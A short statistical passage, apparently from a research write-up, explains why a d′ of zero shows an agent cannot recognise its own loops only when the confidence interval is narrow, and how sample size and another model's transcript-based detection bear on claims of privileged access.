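A d′ of zero is convincing evidence that an agent can't recognise its loops only if the confidence interval is narrow. If an agent changed course in 65% of 100 independent loops and 65% of 100 productive tasks, the interval would be about −0.36 to 0.36, so the agent might still have a weak ability to recognise loops. With 1,000 of each, the interval would shrink to about −0.11 to 0.11.

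If another model spots the agent's loops just as well from the transcript, this counts against privileged access but not against recognition.
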